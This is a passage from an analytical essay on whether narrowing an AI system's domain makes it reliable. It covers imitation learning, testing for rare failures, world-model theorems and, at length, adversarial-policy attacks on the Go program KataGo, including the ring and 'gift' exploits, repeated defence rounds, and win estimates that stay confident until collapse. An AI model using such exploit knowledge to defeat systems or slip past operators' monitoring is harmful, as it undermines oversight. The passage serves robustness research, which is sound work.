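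They tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track floating in space that a kart can fall off. A human player supplied the correct steering. With ordinary imitation, recording more of the human's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

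The same kind of failure occurred in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the imitating agent had no example of how to get over one it was already pressed against, and it sometimes got stuck there. More of the teacher's play again did not help, while DAgger produced those positions and taught the agent what to do in them.

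The improvement in the theoretical bound depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let *u* be the largest extra loss from one wrong action if the teacher took over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that, in a task of *T* steps, an agent with error rate ε on the states its own actions lead to has an extra loss of at most *uT*ε. If the teacher could always recover with a loss of three steps, the bound for the 100-step task is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, *u* is about as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

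Restricting an agent's actions can therefore be more useful than restricting its subject matter. For an airline agent, sending a refund to the wrong account has a much larger *u* than drafting an incorrect refund that a clerk can delete, although both tasks are in the same domain.

DAgger also needs a teacher who is available throughout training and a place where the half-trained agent can fail safely. When a kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle. A road vehicle would need a safety driver or a simulator, and a simulator's distribution differs from that of real roads.

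### When errors need not compound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from recorded demonstrations can avoid the quadratic growth. The older analysis counts how often the agent's choice differs from the teacher's. They instead train the agent with the logarithmic loss, which is already standard in language models. The agent assigns a probability to each possible action and receives a penalty of ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the action the teacher took. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%.

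Their analysis treats each complete run as one unit. An agent that matches the teacher throughout a run loses no reward, and one that departs anywhere can lose at most the run's full reward. The agent's average loss is therefore limited by the chance that it departs at least once during a run. Foster and colleagues show that this chance shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, however long each run is. When the teacher always does the same thing in the same state, the chance is the same whether the teacher or the agent is in control, so they can use data from the teacher's runs to draw conclusions about the agent's.

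For a set of *N* candidate agents, one of which matches the teacher exactly, they prove that with probability at least 1 − η

shortfall ≤ 8*R* ln(2*N*/η) / *n*,

where *R* is the most a run can be worth and *n* is the number of demonstrated runs. With 2²⁰ candidates and η = 0.01, about 15,300 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 1% of a run's possible value. The figure is the same for runs of 100 steps and runs of 1,000. If each step is worth up to 1, the loss in steps then grows in proportion to *T* and not to its square.

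This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They start from a given error rate per step, and an agent about which nothing else is known can still lose *T*²ε. Foster and colleagues start from a number of complete demonstrations, which under their assumptions limits the chance that the agent ever departs from the demonstrated behavior during a run. That limit does not rise with the length of the run, whereas under the older bound the chance can be as large as *T*ε.

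Those assumptions are demanding. One of the candidates must reproduce the teacher exactly. The agent must use the same adjustable numbers at every step, as current language models do. If it had a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates would grow with the length of the task and the quadratic growth would return. The teacher must also be consistent. Foster and colleagues prove that if the teacher sometimes acts differently in the same state and every step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss fixed can grow with the square of the task's length. No method can avoid this growth in general, even one that can question the teacher during training.

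They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, using teachers that had learned by trial and error. As runs got longer, the imitator's shortfall, adjusted for the greater value of longer runs, stayed about the same for the robot and fell slightly for BeamRider. Results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear-cut.

The kart probably did not meet these conditions. Its controller was a simple weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken image, so it is unlikely to have matched a human driver exactly, and people do not steer identically on every lap. Foster and colleagues accept that interactive methods such as DAgger probably help in practice, for reasons that existing theory doesn't explain well. Restricting a task can bring it closer to Foster and colleagues' assumptions. For example, a clerk who follows a written procedure for one kind of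 refund is more consistent and easier to imitate than one who handles every complaint by judgement.

### How much testing rare failures need

Engineers can also ignore how a system learned and test it directly. Suppose it completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The sample-size formula gives the same result for one rule fixed in advance, because ln *H* is then zero and ln(1/0.05) is just under 3.

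Medical researchers use this "rule of three" to report on drugs that have caused no observed harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no harmful events doesn't show that a drug never causes them, and recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used the rule in planning. If none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000.

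| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. When failures are both rare and deadly, showing that their rate is low enough takes an impractical number of trials, as in trying to prove a driverless car safe by mileage alone.

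The trials must also be independent and come from the distribution in use. Running the same 30 cases 100 times does not amount to 3,000 trials. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes about patients of different ages and sexes. An error-free test on 3,000 apples from an ordinary season includes only about three with hail pits, which is too few for the shortcut. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63% on the error rate for pitted apples, so the test provides almost no evidence about how the machine will do after a storm.

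A closed domain offers a way around this. Since the packing house can list its 20 kinds of blemish, it can test each kind separately, along with apples that have none. If the machine makes no mistakes on about 600 apples of each kind, or 12,700 in all, the packing house can be 95% confident that the machine's error rate is below 1% on all 21 kinds at once. The error rate is then below 1% on any mixture of those kinds, even if a hailstorm changes the proportions.

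This guarantee is much stronger than an average, and it is an advantage of restriction, because nobody can write such a list for the open road or for everything a customer might type. But it holds only if the test apples within each kind are typical of those to come. If the storm leaves deeper pits than any the engineers tested, the guarantee for "hail pits" no longer applies.

Testing rare conditions on purpose is a familiar method in engineering. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend it because random tests may seldom reach the conditions that carry most of the risk. Engineers can run the system through more cycles, feed it corrupted or hostile inputs, or test it in bad weather or with failing tools. The failure rate in such a test is not the rate in ordinary use, and engineers can convert one into the other only if they know how often each condition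 occurs in ordinary use.

Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability holds only while the conditions it depends on stay materially unchanged, and that changing a model, prompt or tool requires retesting whatever the change affects. After such a change, three million successful trials of an airline agent may provide little evidence about the new version's reliability.

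### Limits that restriction removes, reduces or leaves

Restricting the domain removes a limit when it permanently excludes a whole class of input. If melons can't get onto the belt, the grader doesn't need a rule for melons or tests on them. If the packing house serves only one buyer, the right answers don't change between training and use.

Restricting the domain reduces the number of examples needed, the harm from compounding errors, and the ways the distribution can shift. The size of these gains depends on the kind of restriction. Halving the number of blemishes reduced the number of training apples needed by less than 40%, while dividing a 100-step task into ten parts with resets cut the bound on compounding errors by 90%.

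The limit of 3/*n* doesn't depend on how wide the domain is, so a Go program needs as many clean trials as a general assistant to rule out the same failure rate. A narrow system's trials may be easier to run, though, especially if a computer can do it.

Premise 1 is therefore sound if it means good average performance on an unchanged distribution. It supports reliability only if premise 2 covers how often each input occurs as well as which inputs are allowed, or if engineers test every kind of input separately. Both conditions are hardest to meet when an opponent can study the finished system and choose its inputs.

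## Theorems on what general agents must learn

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs an internal model of its surroundings. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it and react. People on the other side often cite a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a controller can satisfy the theorem by taking the same action in every situation.

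Two newer results from Google DeepMind are more precise. One shows that an agent can't cope with changed conditions without knowing how its surroundings work, and the other shows the same for pursuing many different goals. Both matter for premise 4, that a system can have all the competence its job needs without general competence.

### Coping with changed conditions

Suppose a clinic trains a program to guess from patients' sleep whether they are anxious. Its records look like this:

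| | Sleeps badly | Sleeps well |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 54% | 6% |
| Calm | 4% | 36% |

The program learns to answer "anxious" for bad sleepers and "calm" for good ones, and it is right 90% of the time. Then the clinic gives every patient a sleeping pill that always works. Everyone now sleeps well, so the program answers "calm" for everyone.

Whether that is a good answer depends on the direction of causation, which the table doesn't show. If anxiety causes bad sleep, the pills leave 60% of patients anxious, so the program is right only 40% of the time and would do better to call everyone anxious. If bad sleep causes anxiety, the patients become like people who naturally sleep well, of whom only 6 in 42 are anxious, and the program is right 86% of the time. The records fit both explanations equally well, so collecting more of them would not show which is right.

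A causal model supplies the missing information. It consists of a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the probability of each effect given its direct causes. Someone with the model can calculate what the pills will do.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps its losses low under a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data. The set consists of shifts that change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, and random mixtures of those shifts. For example, the clinic could fix everyone's sleep at "good" or add an hour to every night. The agent knows which shift has happened but can't retrain. Knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that had to detect the shift itself would still need the same knowledge.

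The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. In the clinic, suppose a share *q* of patients take the sleeping pill, and the rest take a drug that makes them sleep well and feel calm. All patients now sleep well, so the agent has to give the same answer for everyone. If anxiety causes bad sleep, the chance that a patient is anxious is 0.6*q*, so the best answer changes from "calm" to "anxious" when *q* passes 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. An observer who raises *q* and sees the answer change at that point can calculate that 60% of patients on the sleeping pill are anxious. The same share were anxious before taking it, so the observer learns that better sleep did not calm them. With more variables, the observer starts from the direct causes of the agent's success and then works back through their causes.

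If an agent always makes the best decision, its decisions reveal the exact causal model of its environment, except in a few finely tuned environments. If its losses are small but not zero, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to those losses, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and recovered the causal structure from the agents' decisions.

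The agent needs to know only about variables that affect its success or the evidence it sees. In the clinic, it can ignore the colour of the waiting room if that affects neither. But its model must include causes that the agent never observes, and these may lie well outside the subject of its job.

The theorem also assumes that the agent copes with every shift in the set, on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to need a less complete model, though they don't prove how much less. Restricting the domain can therefore help. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A program that stays on one ward can rely on correlations instead of this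 causal knowledge if the treatments there never change.

Their proof covers only tasks such as diagnosis or labelling, in which the agent's decision doesn't affect what it is judging. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and uses tools.

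### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues hold the conditions fixed and vary the goals. They call an agent "general" if it can achieve many goals in a single environment, which could be one warehouse. Such an agent could still be a narrow system, useless anywhere else.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, *P*. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

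A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. It can also require a particular action. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

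The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 30% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard on every composite goal up to depth *n*.

Either-or goals reveal what an agent has learned, because its choice between the alternatives depends on which is more likely to succeed. For example, suppose a robot has a sticky drawer that opens on 30% of pulls and then slides shut again. Its goal is to press a green or a red button and then pull the drawer ten times, with the drawer opening at most *k* times if it pressed green first, or more than *k* times if it pressed red first. The robot can't influence how often the drawer opens, so the only choice that matters is which button it presses first.

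| *k* | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Buttons that an agent with δ = 0.5 may press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | green |

As *k* rises, the best agent switches from red to green at 3, and from this an observer can estimate that the drawer opens on about 3 pulls in 10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 20% to 40%. The observer only needs to see which button the agent presses first, and doesn't need to inspect the agent's internals or know how engineers trained it.

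Repeating this for every action and outcome produces a complete world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome with *P* = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.32 at depth 11. The estimate could then lie anywhere between 0.18 and 0.82, which is too wide a range for a useful model. At depth 101 the bound falls to 0.10.

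Even an agent that does badly can need a good model. With δ = 0.9, it has to do only a tenth as well as the best agent, but the bound at depth 501 is again 0.10, because pressing the wrong button often leaves almost no chance of success. If a drawer opens on half of all pulls, it is very unlikely to open on fewer than a third of 250 pulls, and an agent that bets on that will not achieve even a tenth of the best success rate.

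Relative to the true probability, the bound is much weaker for rare outcomes. If *P* is 0.001, then at depth 101 and δ = 0.5 the error can be as large as 0.0063, more than six times the true probability. So an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible and still be competent at every goal of depth 101, even though that accident may be the event that matters most for its reliability.

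### Agents that need no model

Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover a world model from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Suppose a robot must open one of two drawers with a single pull, and it always chooses the left one. That choice is optimal if the left drawer opens 90% of the time and the right one 80%, but also if the figures are 2% and 1%, or if both drawers open equally often at any rate. The robot's choice shows only that the left drawer opens at least as often as the right, so the probability for either drawer could be anything from 0% to 100%.

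This supports premise 4 for tasks that a single answer completes. An apple grader or a spam filter can work perfectly without modeling the consequences of its decisions. The exemption covers fewer of Drexler's bounded services than it might seem to, because a bounded service can still have many steps. For example, a service that arranges a trip and then stops is bounded, but the trip may involve dozens of sub-goals that depend on one another.

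An agent that doesn't need a world model may still have one, since the theorem shows only that the model can't be recovered from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. A record of the current position isn't a full world model, but it goes beyond a list of moves, even though the training rewarded only predicting the next move. Giving a system a task with a short horizon therefore doesn't ensure that its knowledge stays narrow, which matters to anyone who wants narrow systems because of what they can't do.

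The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with only one goal. A robot that always heads for the same charging station needs to store only one direction for each state, however long the journey. An observer can learn from its choices which way it goes, but very little about what would happen if it went another way. AlphaGo is close to this case because it plans many moves ahead, but always in order to win. The theorem would apply only if it could also pursue arbitrary other goals on the same board.

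But the theorem's proof requires only a small family of simple either-or goals, and the resulting model contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Engineers who train an agent on a modest range of long tasks may therefore give it the knowledge for many tasks they never intended. They can still limit its actions, but limiting its goals does less to limit what it knows.

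### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of training, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, and then queried them with goals of different depths.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. Good performance on average was still enough for the method to recover a fairly accurate model. At the greatest depth tested, 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of training and 0.031 for those with 10,000.

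Deeper goals helped the well-trained agents much more. Going from depth 10 to depth 600 halved the error for agents trained on 10,000 steps, from 0.066 to 0.031, but only reduced it from 0.171 to 0.155 for those trained on 500. This is probably because the poorly trained agents had inaccurate models, and deeper goals can't recover information that an agent never learned.

These agents were built to learn a world model and plan with it. The recovery method used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether choices reveal a model. It doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model acquires one through training, though according to the theorem it must if it is good enough at enough goals. The experiment's environment also had only 20 states, far fewer than a warehouse, and Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

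### Randomness, hidden states and time limits

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but with a tradeoff.

The bound applies to an agent that may act at random only if δ is below 0.5. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between green and red always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the drawer. The figures of 0.32 and 0.10 above use δ = 0.5, so they hold only for agents that don't randomise. With δ = 0.4 and *P* = 0.5, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.09 for a deterministic agent and 0.18 for one that may randomise. The difference matters for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random.

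Cifuentes also shows that the result still holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, or even none of it, because the goals still refer to the true states. A blind robot can achieve "open the drawer at most three times" without ever finding out that it has done so, but it must still have the right probability to press the right button. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds, because an agent that always sees the same thing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

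Almost every real job penalizes slowness, and Cifuentes notes that such a penalty might also make the theorem false. In these proofs, "eventually" can mean after any number of steps, so the blind robot can reach the drawer by wandering at random.

Cifuentes strengthens the theorem in another respect by showing that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal needs only two alternatives, such as the drawer opening three times in a row or staying shut eight times in a row. For deterministic agents, the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than 1/√*n*.

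All of this work still assumes that the probabilities stay the same. That assumption fails for a drawer that loosens with use and for an opponent who studies the agent and changes tactics.

### Long tasks in a narrow domain

Narrowing the domain doesn't make the required model less accurate. The error bound depends on goal depth, the failure rate and the transition probability being estimated, not on the number of states. A robot that must handle goals of depth 101 in one storeroom needs estimates as accurate as those of a robot that must handle them across a whole city.

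The storeroom robot needs to learn far fewer transition probabilities. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 of them, while one with 200 states and the same actions has 200,000. The robot also needs no model of the street if nothing outside the storeroom affects what happens inside.

An agent has even less to learn if its environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues show that pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment takes strictly less knowledge than adapting to a changed one. An agent can plan perfectly well from the probability that two things will happen together, without knowing which causes the other, as long as nobody intervenes on either of them. The agent in the clinic example could therefore plan from the table of probabilities without knowing the direction of causation.

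They conclude that guarantees of this kind are limited to "solvable" domains, where an agent can feasibly learn how the environment behaves and use that knowledge to plan far ahead. In other domains, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks it hasn't practised, and the agent will have to keep learning while it works. Restricting the domain can make an unsolvable domain solvable, which is a reason to do it that has nothing to do with the number of training examples. For example, removing people, weather and other moving machines from a storeroom may leave an environment that an agent can learn almost completely.

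However, the restriction has to remove those influences from the job itself, and a narrow job description often doesn't remove them. An airline's rebooking agent has a narrow subject, but whether a stranded passenger gets home may depend on a storm, a strike at another airport and what the passenger agrees to in a long conversation. If the agent must handle many such goals from start to finish, its environment includes all of these, and modeling them accurately takes much broader knowledge than the airline's booking rules. The airline can shrink the environment by having the agent only look up available seats while a person plans the journey, but then the person supplies the broader knowledge.

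## Adversarial experiments on Go programs

Go is about as favorable a case as any task can be for the argument that restricting the domain makes a system reliable. Its rules are fixed, both players see every stone, and nothing outside the board affects the game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give two more reasons to expect a Go program to withstand attack. An opponent can influence the program only by making legal moves, and because Go is already a contest, engineers don't have to give up ordinary skill to gain resistance to attack.

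Go programs are also far stronger than people. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, values the head start at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

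### Self-play and tree search

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo runs a tree search. It follows a promising move, a promising reply and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, where the network estimates who is winning. That estimate raises or lowers the value of every move on the path. Each pass is called a visit, and KataGo picks its move after a set number of visits.

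KataGo learns by self-play. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its win estimates to the results of the games. The improved network then plays the next games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an idealised form of self-play provably arrives at play that no opponent can exploit. They tested whether KataGo's actual training had done so.

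### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its one advantage was access to KataGo's network, which anyone can download. It could run the network on any position, and it used the output to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. An untrained program loses almost every game to KataGo, so the team first trained the adversary against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

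The first weakness Wang and colleagues found in KataGo was easy to fix. A game of Go ends when both players pass. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It also beat the unpatched KataGo, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet human amateurs can beat this adversary, so it can't be beating KataGo through general skill at Go.

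### The encircling group

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary leaves a small group of its own for KataGo to surround. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the few stones inside it, an easy move that an amateur would make. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

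For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. Someone who watched for low confidence would step in too late. The attack therefore counts against premise 3, that the system or its operators notice trouble, as well as premise 2, that a fixed domain keeps inputs similar to those in training.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would beat practically anyone. A poster in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* passed on a report that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had also used the weakness. People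 have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the flaw is not limited to one network.

### Adding the missing positions

An obvious remedy is to put rings into the training games, which David Wu, KataGo's developer, began doing in December 2022. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which the attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

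This defence reduced the original adversary's win rate to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended network, using 8% as much compute as the defence had used. Its win rate rose to 92%, and its strategy changed only slightly.

Wu added positions from their newer attacks in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring-building adversary against the May 2024 network, and it also won most of its games. Training it and the earlier adversaries it was developed from took the equivalent of about 3,700 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network had taken about 4,500 days, so the extra positions did not increase the computing needed for a successful attack.

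Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to take one back. The adversary arranges the stones so that this recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which most versions of the rules forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had the information about the forbidden move, because the network's input marks every point where this rule applies. The gift adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider that network superhuman.

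### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training positions came from attacks that people had already noticed. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by training the defender against the latest adversary, then training the adversary against the improved defender, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the defender's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. With at least a modest amount of search, the defender learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, and it still beat the earlier ones.

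The researchers then trained a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took 1,400 processor-days, less than 5% of the defender's 28,300. But most of the defender's training had gone into learning Go in the first place, so the fairer comparison is with the nine rounds, which added about 6,600 processor-days. The attack took roughly a fifth of that.

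The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the defended one in 66% of games.

The adversaries in all nine rounds built rings, but the rings differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences and can defend against every version in the same way, whereas the network had to learn the versions more or less separately.

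### A different architecture

The programs that lost to the ring attack probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. One explanation was that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails when a group is large and curls back on itself.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant points on the board can influence each other directly. They trained it only on its own games so that it could not inherit the flaw from a convolutional program. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move. An adapted adversary still beat it in 78% of games when it used twice as many visits. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits, even though it loses to amateurs and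 had not been trained against a transformer.

This rules out convolution as the sole cause, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect self-play, which all these programs have in common.

### How far more search helps

Tseng and colleagues report the 92% figure without stating the search setting, which strongly affects the win rates below. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

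| KataGo-style program | Adversary | Adversary's win rate, by the program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023, added positions | Adapted ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, more added positions | Another adapted ring attack | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
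| After nine rounds | New adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |

More search helped in every case, but by very different amounts. It almost eliminated the new adversary's wins against the nine-round defender, while sixteen times as much search lowered the attack's win rate against the May 2024 network only from 75% to 56%. Search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it corrects an error only when it looks far enough ahead for the capture to become obvious. Wang and colleagues' adversary still won 72% of 50 test games when the defender used ten million visits per move, which they note takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

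### KataGo since 2024

These experiments ended in 2024. According to the update log of KataGo's public training run, the run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. The log contains no mention of ring attacks. Nobody appears to have published a successful attack on the new networks or a test in which they withstood one. The earlier transformer's defeat is a reason not to assume that the switch fixed the problem, but that program was far weaker and wasn't trained on ring positions.

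### Legal positions that self-play does not visit

Every position in these attacks is legal, so the attacks involve distribution shift inside a closed domain. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack one in self-play, so the games contain few examples that would correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equal opponent with identical reasoning discourages exploration in this way.

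Listing and testing every kind of input is harder for a Go programmer than for the packing house, which could prepare for a hailstorm by testing each of its 20 kinds of blemish. Nobody had thought to list "rings" before the adversary found them, and it later turned out that the network could treat two rings as different kinds of input.

### Rare opponents and rising costs

Defenders of restriction can argue that hardly anyone faces an opponent trained to make the system fail, which is a good argument where nobody gains from such failures. KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it heavily, yet Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses before they did. A player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games loses very little because of them. But attacks become more likely when people know about a weakness and want to exploit it. After the ring strategy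 became public, online players found further variations on their own, and a strategy that works against one frozen copy of a program works against every copy.

Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. Tseng and colleagues propose a more modest standard, which they call human robustness. A program fails it if there are moments when a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently get a much better result. KataGo and all the defended versions fail even this test, because an amateur can save the ring practically every time.

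The defences did make some attacks harder. After Wu added ring positions, Wang and colleagues needed more computing for each gain in win rate, and they thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could put an attack out of practical reach. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding it, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But the program's owner would have to find most of those attacks in advance, and in their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

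### Games with a guarantee

In some games, researchers can prove that a program has no serious weakness. The proofs concern exploitability, the best average score any opponent could achieve against the program minus the score the same opponent could get against perfect play.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the opponent gains 0.1 per game on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. Every strategy averages zero against a player who mixes the three equally, so that player's exploitability is zero.

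A Go player who alternates colours can expect to win at most half its games against perfect play. The original adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. An attack can establish only a minimum, because a better opponent may exist. It can also reveal a blunder without raising the minimum. The 42% win rate against the nine-round defender is below the 50% that an exact copy of that defender would achieve, but it is still alarming because the winning program uses a crude strategy built around one trick.

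In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions. A program that follows the proof cannot lose, however strangely its opponent plays. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues came close to solving heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They developed a strategy through a form of self-play and established its guarantee by calculating the best possible reply to it across the whole game. On average, that reply wins less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

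Guarantees of this kind cover any line of play an opponent might choose, so they hold whatever the distribution. Restricting the domain can make them possible when the domain is small enough to calculate. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, while Wang and colleagues give about 10¹⁷² for Go, far too many for anyone to compute KataGo's exploitability exactly. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) observe more generally, in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, that solvers designed to minimise exploitability typically don't scale to games with complex sets of possible moves.

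Methods that only approximate unexploitable play can handle larger games. Tseng and colleagues point to DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. They suggest that its training method might automatically find and remove weaknesses like the ring, but success would not prove that the resulting program is unexploitable.

Shrinking the board helps, but it doesn't settle every position. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network trained further on 9×9 positions alone, including many that the main networks had badly misjudged. It is one of the strongest networks on that board but is no longer accurate on other sizes. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most openings rated as draws in the 2024 book are still rated that way, but the evaluations of some other variations have changed greatly.

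### Removing an agent's options

Researchers can also use small games to study what happens when someone changes the actions available to an agent. In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), an attacker deletes some of an agent's legal actions at chosen decision points, always leaving at least one. The attacker learns by trial and error which deletions do the most damage while the agent keeps training by self-play.

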